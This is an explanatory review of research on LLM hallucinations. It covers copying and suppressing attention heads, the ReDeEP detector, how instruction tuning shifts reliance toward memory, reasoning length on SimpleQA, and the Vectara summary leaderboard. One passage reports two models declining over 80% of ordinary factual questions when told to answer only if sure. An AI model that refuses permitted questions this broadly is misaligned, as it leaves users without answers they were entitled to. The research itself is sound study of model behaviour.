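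GPT-2 small repeated the false word in 96% of cases. To see how this happened, the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to the hidden states after each layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. The scores of both words rose from layer to layer, and the false word's score began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Attention heads contributed more to the gap than feed-forward layers did.

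Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the contributions in favour of the true word. Both gave most of their weight to the false word in the prompt and lowered its score, but neither did much to raise the true word's score. In the BMW example, such a head would lower the score of "Hamburg" rather than raise the score of "Munich".

Suppression might also explain some answers that match neither the passage nor the model's memory. If the network lowers the score of the passage's answer without raising the score of the remembered one, a third answer can score highest. Such answers were common in several of the behavioural tests, though nobody has traced them to suppression.

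Ortu and colleagues then made these two heads give the false word five times as much weight. Changing only 2 of the 33,264 attention values in GPT-2 small raised the share of true completions from 4% to 50%. Changing three values in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

Models also gave the remembered word more often when it was similar in meaning to the word in the passage. Pythia did so in almost 45% of cases at the highest similarity. In ClashEval, by contrast, models were less likely to accept a document's value when it was further from the one they remembered. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of answer, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

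In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true word first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although the prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew. After they removed the other prompts, the main findings, including the suppression of the false word, held for both original models. Three further tests suggest that the findings apply much more narrowly.

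First, the researchers replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" With no change to its heads, GPT-2 small then gave the true answer about half the time, compared with 5% for the original format. The original format encourages the model to repeat a sentence it has just read, so much of the copying probably had little to do with treating the passage as true. When they also strengthened the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones 2,751 to 175, but about a third of the answers were neither.

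Second, more than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", contained the answer. Strengthening the two heads led GPT-2 small to give mostly true answers in only three subject areas. In the others, it still mostly repeated the false word.

Third, the method barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of about the same size as Pythia. Only one head stood out as favoring the false word. Switching it off raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%, and strengthening the two main heads that favored the true word had a similar effect. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether newer models spread the work over more heads or their measurements miss the important ones.

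### Longer answers and lost text

Questions with one-word answers poorly represent the work of an assistant that summarises a report. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used whole responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that people had checked against the supplied text. They studied the chat version of Llama 2 7B and gave each token it wrote two scores.

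The external context score measures how closely a token resembles the part of the passage that a head was drawing on. For each head, the researchers took the 10% of passage tokens with the highest weights and averaged their hidden states from the last layer, giving e. They compared this with the last-layer hidden state x of the token being scored:

external context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and it is 1 if they point in the same direction. If a head gives most of its weight to "Hamburg", the score should be high when the model writes "Hamburg" and lower when it writes "Munich".

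The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction:

parametric knowledge score = JSD(q_before ‖ q_after)

Here q_before and q_after are the probabilities the model would give to each possible next token if it stopped just before or just after the layer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A layer that shifted most of the probability from "Hamburg" to "Munich" would get a high score.

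Hallucinated responses had lower external context scores than accurate ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher parametric knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers. The heads most strongly related to hallucination also tended to copy tokens, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 on two measures.

Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when copying heads fail to carry the passage's information through and late feed-forward layers add too much information from memory. The scores don't quite establish this. An unsupported statement will usually resemble the passage less than a supported one, whatever caused it, so a low external context score may largely reflect the lack of support rather than its cause. The second score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not whether the layer adds a remembered fact, a guess or something else.

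They also checked whether the heads had missed the relevant text. In 77.5% of the hallucinated responses, GPT-4o judged that the part of the passage given the most weight was enough to reveal the error. So the model had usually drawn on the right part of the passage but still wrote something that conflicted with it. The researchers suggest that the cause may be suppressing heads like those in GPT-2, but they didn't test this.

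To detect hallucinations, they combined the two scores:

H = α · (parametric knowledge scores) − β · (external context scores)

The sums cover only the layers and heads most closely related to hallucination, and α and β are positive weights fitted to data. A second version compares whole segments of the passage and the response instead of single tokens. The table compares that version with the best of the other detectors on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second set of tasks with accurate documents. Each number is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated response higher than a randomly chosen accurate one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

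| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | Best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The detector ranked first in every comparison, but on RAGTruth it led by only about two points. With Llama 2 7B, it would still rank about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. A detector can also be useful without revealing the cause of an error.

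### What an intervention can prove

To test their explanation, Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the weights of 32 copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of the accurate responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did, which supports the explanation.

This shows that those parts can affect an accurate response, but not that they caused the original hallucinations, because a layer at ten times its normal strength is far outside its ordinary range. Jin and colleagues disabled late feed-forward layers instead and found almost no effect on one-word answers. The models and tasks differ, so both results could be right, but the role of late feed-forward layers remains unsettled.

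Jin and colleagues' intervention has a similar weakness. Switching off memory heads makes a model follow the passage, but this doesn't show that an ordinary error started in those heads, since it could have started elsewhere, for example in a misread sentence. They acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not test what else the model loses without them.

The division between memory heads and context heads is also less stable than the names suggest. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads of the two kinds switched roles after slight changes in how much the passage conflicted with memory. Jeripity Venkata likewise treats the labels as describing a head's main function, not its only one. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the important heads also vary with the subject, so heads chosen using questions about capitals may not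 help much in explaining how a model reads a staff handbook.

### Where the preference for memory comes from

The simplest explanation for why memory overrides a passage is repetition. Each training text that places BMW in Munich adjusts the weights so that "Munich" becomes a little more likely after similar words. A passage in a prompt appears once and doesn't change the weights. This fits the finding that several models are less likely to follow false documents about subjects with many Wikipedia page views.

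However, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) controlled the strength of the model's prior knowledge instead of estimating it, and found that rules the model saw more often in training resisted contrary evidence less. The study tested rules that a model uses to make decisions over time, with unreliable evidence, so the result may not apply to facts such as the location of a head office. Still, it weakens the case for repetition as a general explanation.

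In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train a model on example requests with good responses, partly so that it will use the material a user supplies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured how this training affects a model's reliance on supplied text that conflicts with its memory. Reliance rose at first, as expected, but then gradually fell. The decline began quite early in training, while scores on standard benchmarks were still improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it.

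*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises the cause that Goyal and colleagues propose. Many training examples include a passage containing an answer the model already knows. If a passage states that BMW is based in Munich and the correct response is "Munich", the model can get it right by reading or by remembering, and training on many such examples makes it rely more on memory. The early rise may come from the examples that require the model to read the passage, before it has learned what it can from them.

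In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that tuning can weaken a model's ability to extract information from supplied text. According to the 2024 version of their paper, few requests in three common tuning datasets depend on earlier text in the conversation. They suggest that the model therefore learns to give the user's text less weight.

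Two studies from 2026 compared base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with their tuned versions. In one, *Rewired or Gated?*, tuned models from three families followed a short, unsupported false statement much less often than the base models did. When the false text was a coherent passage that offered evidence, the difference almost disappeared, and both versions followed it in 88% to 100% of cases. After the short statement, tuned models were also more likely to give neither the false answer nor the one they remembered. Google's Gemma did this on no prompts before tuning and on 48 after.

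These results suggest that tuning makes models less willing to accept a bare assertion, rather than making them favor memory in general. If so, a company that supplies full handbook pages would lose little from tuning. However, the effect of a bare assertion also depends on the model. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both tuned, almost always followed a single false sentence.

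*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally followed supplied statements that contradicted their memory at least as often as tuned models did. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the supplied statement 18.1% more. Fouilhé and colleagues had also found that tuning reduced reliance on memory in the Qwen3 family. The Qwen3 results suggest that developers can tune a model without making it rely more on memory, but comparisons of finished models can't show which part of the training made the difference.

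## What longer reasoning does when there is no document

The fourth assumption is that a model will use longer reasoning to check its answer against the text. Longer reasoning may also change how often a model is wrong when it has no text, so testing this assumption requires a baseline from closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory.

### Fourteen models thinking for longer

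Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 that resemble web searches, and 824 that combine several facts. They lengthened the reasoning in three ways:

- For OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, they raised a setting called reasoning effort.
- For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the number of tokens suggested for thinking, from 256 to 2,048 in Gemini's case.
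- For the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

For most models, the prompt included an instruction to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not get this instruction because, with it, they declined to answer more than 80% of the questions.

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort and got almost the same number of questions right. The two Gemini models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, but mainly because the smallest budget had cut their reasoning off partway. Their accuracy stopped improving at 1,024 tokens.

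The share of all SimpleQA questions answered incorrectly changed much more. It rose by about 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b (a small open model from OpenAI), 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for one of DeepSeek's smaller models.

Most of this reflects how willing the models were to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b newly got wrong at high effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort and answered the other 5.0% correctly. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined in 93.1% of cases. These shares are consistent with the flat accuracy, though they would be high anyway for a model that knows few of the answers, because it has few correct answers to lose or gain.

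Zhao and colleagues also used the extra computation to generate up to 15 separate answers and take a majority vote. Accuracy again changed little, but wrong answers fell for all five models tested, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the drop came from abstentions. A likely reason is that wrong guesses vary, while every "I don't know" counts as the same answer and so wins the vote. Several short attempts therefore look safer than one long one for reducing confident errors when a model answers from memory.

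### Inventing support for a first guess

The reasoning traces suggest why a model might answer after first hesitating. gpt-oss-20b was asked what year an award was given. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a list of award winners that it could not open, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly wrote that it seemed to be "getting confirmation" of the amount of a bail bond, although it had no search tool.

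Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms. The percentage was lower at high effort because the model kept writing long after its guess had appeared, and it repeated the guess more often.

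The examples suggest that the extra text could strengthen a guess, but the study doesn't count how many reasoning traces contain invented support. It also doesn't test whether removing the invented details would make the model decline to answer.

### The argument that computing adds no facts

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect flat accuracy, with three premises:

1. The fact is arbitrary. Each of m possible answers is equally likely in advance, and no other fact gives a clue. A stranger's birthday comes close.
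2. The model is fixed. Its weights don't change while it answers, and it has no document or search tool.
3. All the extra computation consists of running this model. A longer trace, a set of sampled answers and a checking pass are all transcripts of its own output, and the final answer depends only on the question and the transcript.

Anything the final answer reveals about the truth must then have come through the weights. If A is the correct answer, M the trained model, T the transcript and R the final answer, then for a given question

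I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each step from the weights to the final answer can lose information about the truth but can't add any. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

Pr(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + ln 2) / ln m

If the weights contain no information about a person's birthday, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time.

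Abstentions count as failures in the theorem, so its bound doesn't force a model to say anything false. The share of questions answered wrongly is the share attempted multiplied by the error rate among those attempts. The theorem limits how many answers can be right, but it doesn't predict whether longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their explanation comes only from observation.

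The conclusion follows from the premises, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much the weights contain, which nobody has measured for a model such as GPT-5. A model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it when answering at once. More computation could then help the model recall the fact without violating the inequality. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and their comparison of little or no reasoning with a modest amount suggests that such recall happens often. These are the SimpleQA results, as percentages of all questions.

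| Model | Right, little or no reasoning | Right, modest reasoning | Wrong, little or no reasoning | Wrong, modest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

GPT-5 doubled its right answers with an average of fewer than 500 reasoning tokens. Qwen3-8B found no more right answers, but it declined about 67% of the questions instead of 19%. Gemini went the other way and declined only half as often as before, so both its right and its wrong answers increased. A little reasoning can therefore help a great deal, even though further reasoning adds little from memory. (GPT-5 mini did keep gaining from extra effort when it had a search tool.)

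### How reasoning brings up a stored fact

A question such as the year someone received an honour has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off. Its main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and question set, nearly doubling it in some cases. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the gain came from better recall. However, pass@k can also rise when a model's guesses are more varied, and a user usually sees only one answer.

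The researchers tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first, the computational buffer, is that every extra token gives the network another round of calculation, regardless of its content. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The second, factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The table shows the accuracy of single answers, in percent.

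| What precedes the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the length itself mattered. But on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

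To test factual priming, the researchers extracted the facts from each reasoning trace, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning turned off. The model did better with this list than with filler of the same length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered correctly after a list of the first nine but named the seventh after filler. Some lists may still have contained the answer, because the filtering removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question.

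Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts produce most of the benefit of reasoning. They base this on pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, with k as high as 100. For single answers, meaningless filler recovered roughly three-quarters or more of the gain, so the recalled facts may matter less to an ordinary user.

The recalled facts can also be false. The researchers used a version of Gemini with web search to check each fact in up to 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

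Hard questions probably cause both false facts in the traces and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The gap shrank considerably but didn't disappear. In a fitted line, each additional 10 points of accuracy with clean traces corresponded to about 8.5 points with flawed ones. The researchers didn't plant false facts in otherwise identical traces, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the filler experiment. The comparison also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

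Keeping only the reasoning traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified. Checking those facts required web search, so this doesn't get around the information limit. A developer with access to search could give the model the search results instead.

### Answers that thinking corrects and spoils

Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy even when it makes the model get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted such questions for five sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without thinking. In the table, "corrected" is the share of all questions whose answers changed from wrong to right with thinking, and "spoiled" is the share whose answers changed from right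 to wrong.

| Model | TriviaQA: corrected | Spoiled | NQ_Open: corrected | Spoiled | PopQA: corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4B | 12.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 8B | 11.7 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 14B | 10.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 32B | 10.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

With thinking, the 8B model got about one in seven of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly without thinking wrong. The published example is a question about which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. On school mathematics problems, thinking changed fewer than 2% of answers from right to wrong at every model size, probably because the problem contains what the model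 needs to check its work.

Wang and colleagues call answers that were marked right without thinking but wrong with it "thinking-induced hallucinations", which probably overstates the effect. They counted abstentions as wrong, so some of these answers may have become "I don't know". Some answers would also change if the model were asked twice without thinking. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table how many answers thinking itself worsened or corrected, although the net gain is more reliable.

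### Reasoning training and reasoning length

Developers train reasoning models to write long traces before answering, so comparing one with an ordinary model mixes the effect of that training with the effect of a longer trace. Claims that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones often rest on this kind of comparison.

In *PhantomBench*, which asks about concepts that don't exist, two reasoning models invented details more often than most ordinary models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, invented details for 55% to 80% of questions about a concept's meaning, date or place when run at low reasoning effort. But Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, did worse than both on every kind of question. The benchmark didn't compare either reasoning model with the model it was built from, so it can't show that reasoning training caused the difference.

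It also found that gpt-oss-20b invented less at medium effort than at low effort, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for the same model on SimpleQA. But the rates cover only finished answers, and at medium effort the model often hit the length limit before answering. When asked where a made-up term originated, it finished only 24.5% of its responses. The true rate for those questions could be from 11% to 86%, depending on how the unfinished responses would have turned out, compared with 73% at low effort.

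One of the eight comparisons holds even if every unfinished response is counted as a fabrication. For questions about the meaning of invented terms, the medium-effort rate would then be at most 53%, compared with 55% at low effort. The prompts may explain the rest of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues told the model to decline if unsure, so it abstained often at low effort, and many of those abstentions could become errors with longer reasoning. In *PhantomBench*, the model already answered most of the questions at low effort.

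Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, examined how reasoning models are trained. Developers may train a model to imitate long reasoning traces, reward it for correct answers to problems in mathematics and similar subjects (reinforcement learning), or do both in that order. These are some of the accuracies before and after training, in percent.

| Training | Model after training | SimpleQA: before | After | TriviaQA: before | After |
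|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 5.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 15.5 |
| Imitation only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

All four models trained with both stages improved, while most of those trained with only one got worse. Yao and colleagues attribute the losses partly to reasoning traces that repeat themselves and, after reinforcement learning alone, to final answers that don't match the reasoning. "Reasoning model" is therefore too broad a category for a general claim about hallucination. But the study reports only accuracy, so more frequent abstention could explain part of a drop. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four that improved, the study compares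 the same weights with thinking on and off, so that result measures the effect of thinking rather than training.

Two of these studies together give a rough estimate of the separate effects of training and thinking on Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA accuracy. The base model scored 60.6% in Yao and colleagues' test. In Wang and colleagues' test, the trained model scored 59.1% without thinking and 62.8% with it. Training therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and thinking raised it by about 3.7. The comparison seems fair because both studies used the same model as judge and their scores for the trained model with thinking are close (62.3% and 62.8%). However, it covers only one model and one set of fairly easy questions, and the training taught the model more than reasoning.

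Training can also reduce the harm that thinking does. For each question, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers with thinking and two without, then rewarded each answer relative to the average of the eight, which penalizes thinking that does worse than answering directly. Across six question sets, this training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with thinking from 27.6% to 29.6%. But a correct answer earned one point and anything else, including an abstention, lost one. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for guessing, so the trained model may also guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

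## What longer reasoning adds when the document is in the prompt

Without a document, a little reasoning helped models recall facts, and further reasoning mostly changed how willing they were to guess. With a document in the prompt, a model could also use the extra reasoning to check the text, but most studies of longer reasoning don't test whether models do this.

### The experiment that would settle it

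The cleanest test would ask one model the same questions with and without the correct document, at several reasoning budgets. A budget is the number of tokens the model may spend on thinking. If E is the share of all questions answered wrongly, the effect of combining the two remedies is

[E(document, long) − E(document, short)] − [E(none, long) − E(none, short)]

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about the tile company's rules. Without the handbook, it gets 60 wrong after short reasoning and 62 after long reasoning. With the handbook, it gets 20 wrong after short reasoning and 12 after long reasoning. Longer reasoning removes eight errors with the handbook and adds two without it. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −8 − 2 = −10, so the model is probably using the extra reasoning to read the handbook. If the errors with the handbook had risen from 20 to 22 instead,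 the result would be zero, because longer reasoning would have had the same effect with or without the handbook.

The researchers would also have to count abstentions separately and include pages that are on the right subject but lack the answer. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the model was reading better or had just become more or less willing to guess.

Several studies have tested parts of this design. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the reasoning budget without documents and tested web search separately. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget but always supplied the text. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) asked the same questions with and without documents, but ran each model at only one reasoning setting. *HalluHard* comes closer for GPT-5.2, reporting averages with neither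 remedy, with reasoning alone and with both.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini kept improving with extra reasoning effort when it had a search tool, which hints that combining documents with longer reasoning helps. But a model that works longer can also search more often, so the gains may have come from retrieving more text rather than from reading it better.

Setting the same budget in both conditions wouldn't make the reasoning equally long. Do and colleagues found that all their reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning tokens when the prompt contained retrieved passages. They think the models rely on the passages instead of working the answer out. Alternatively, the models may stop as soon as they find an answer, without checking it, which would count against the fourth assumption. We can't tell which happened from the token counts alone.

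### Thinking time and search on climate statements

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with the experts' confidence in them: low, medium, high or very high. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 such statements and asked models to restore them. Random guessing would get 25% right, and three college-educated people without climate expertise got 36.2%. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

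| Setting | Labels right |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 41.7% |
| Best budget (between 64 and 192 tokens) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens, the maximum | 41.7% |
| With web search | 88.3% |

At the maximum budget, the model only recovered its starting accuracy. The early gain was ten statements and could be chance. The later drop was 28 statements, which is harder to attribute to chance, although comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference. On a second task, classifying substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2% at the maximum budget.

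Search made a far larger difference than any reasoning budget, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models understand scientific claims well once they have the right evidence. That may be too generous. The researchers took the statements from IPCC reports, which are online, by looking for sentences that end with a confidence label in parentheses. A search could return the original sentence with its label, which the model would only have to copy. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, or whether a larger budget changed the results with search.

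In the paper's title, "calibration" refers to whether the model rates scientific claims as highly as the experts do. The term usually refers to whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often it is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of thinking. On the cancer task, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. These inflated ratings could mislead a user who asks how settled a finding is, but they don't show that the model became too sure of its own answers.

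### Summaries and the disputed leaderboard

A summary needs no outside knowledge, so missing text can't explain an unsupported detail in one. Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells document-search and hallucination-detection software, has ranked models by how often their summaries contain such details. It gives each model an article to summarize and tells it to use nothing else. Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small model trained only for this task, then scores the summary against the article from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a single added detail can lower the score that far.

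In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared two reasoning models, R1 and o1, with ordinary models from the same companies. It measured hallucination with HHEM and with a Google method that averages ratings from general-purpose language models. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
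|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

Every judge flagged more summaries from DeepSeek's R1 than from V3, but HHEM flagged nearly four times as many and the others about one and a half times as many. On a test of about 1,000 articles, HHEM flagged roughly nine more summaries from OpenAI's o1 than from GPT-4o, while the others flagged roughly five fewer. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning made models less faithful.

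Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, tested whether R1's reasoning text causes its extra hallucinations. The company pasted R1's reasoning traces into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summaries. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When the prompt instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. The reasoning text therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, and Vectara suspects the way DeepSeek trained R1.

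The post also supports the objection that the ranking's judge counts true background added by reasoning models as hallucination. One article described plants found in "an elaborate grow house", and R1's summary called them cannabis. In the terms used here, the summary was factual but not faithful, because the plants were cannabis but the article didn't mention it.

Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but classed 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's as benign, meaning that world knowledge or common sense supported the addition. That leaves 13 summaries from R1 and 12 from V3 with hallucinations that were not benign. The sample is too selective to give overall rates, but it suggests that most of R1's extra hallucinations were benign.

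An addition can be a fault even when it is true. The leaderboard's current prompt tells models not to infer anything or use internal knowledge, so adding "cannabis" breaks the instruction. A lawyer who asks what a contract contains would also want nothing added. But anyone who takes R1's 14.3% rate as the share of summaries with false statements will think R1 did much worse than it did.

### How far to trust the judge

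Vectara argues that HHEM evaluates summaries better than general-purpose models do, partly because its verdicts matched the annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries in that sample. This is weak evidence because the annotators had found hallucinations in 46 of the 50 summaries, so flagging all 50 would have matched their verdicts 92% of the time.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written largely by people who worked at Vectara, reports a stricter test. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a judge catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. Across four sets of summaries labelled by people, the open version of HHEM 2.1 averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, and GPT-4o averaged about 77%. On the hardest set, FaithBench, HHEM scored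 52.6%, but this figure is partly unfair because FaithBench's designers had used HHEM to help select articles on which detectors disagreed.

The paper proposes a better judge, FaithJudge, in which a language model assesses a new summary using the article and other summaries of it where people have marked and classified the hallucinations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the best method without such examples. It also flagged a smaller share of summaries with benign additions, such as true background (34 of 84), than of those with unwanted ones (322 of 396). But it works only on articles for which people have labelled several summaries, so extending it to new material requires more human labelling.

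Vectara later replaced its leaderboard's articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as technical manuals. The judge is now the commercial version of HHEM, so the open version's accuracy is only a rough guide to the judge's. In the launch results, which date from just after Gemini 3 Pro's release, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

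Reasoning models appear to do worse, but the post compares different models rather than the same model with thinking on and off. The leaderboard also lists average summary length but doesn't adjust for it, although the prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result. Its launch post ends by offering HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, and high rates for famous models help promote both. The articles are private, so outsiders can't check the rates. On the other hand, much of the evidence against HHEM comes from the company's own staff. The ranking is useful for finding models that stick closely to a text, but it can't show what longer reasoning does.

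### Questions about an invented world

Like RIKER, *HalluWorld* takes its questions and answers from an invented world, so answers can be scored without a judge. In its grid test, the world has rooms with doors, keys, balls, fires and rising water. The model receives a list of visible objects, a map drawn in text characters, or both along with earlier observations. It answers a question such as how many blue balls it can see. Every wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

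The test always includes the description, since a model could only guess without it. It varies the reasoning budget for two models, which isolates the effect of reasoning on how well they read the description. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers overall and on causal questions, which ask what made something happen or what will happen next.

| Reasoning | GPT-5.5: all | GPT-5.5: causal | Claude Sonnet 4.6: all | Sonnet 4.6: causal |
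|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 24.5 | 7.2 | 19.7 |
| Low | 5.0 | 25.9 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 25.3 | 7.7 | 24.0 |
| High | 4.8 | 24.7 | 8.0 | 25.9 |
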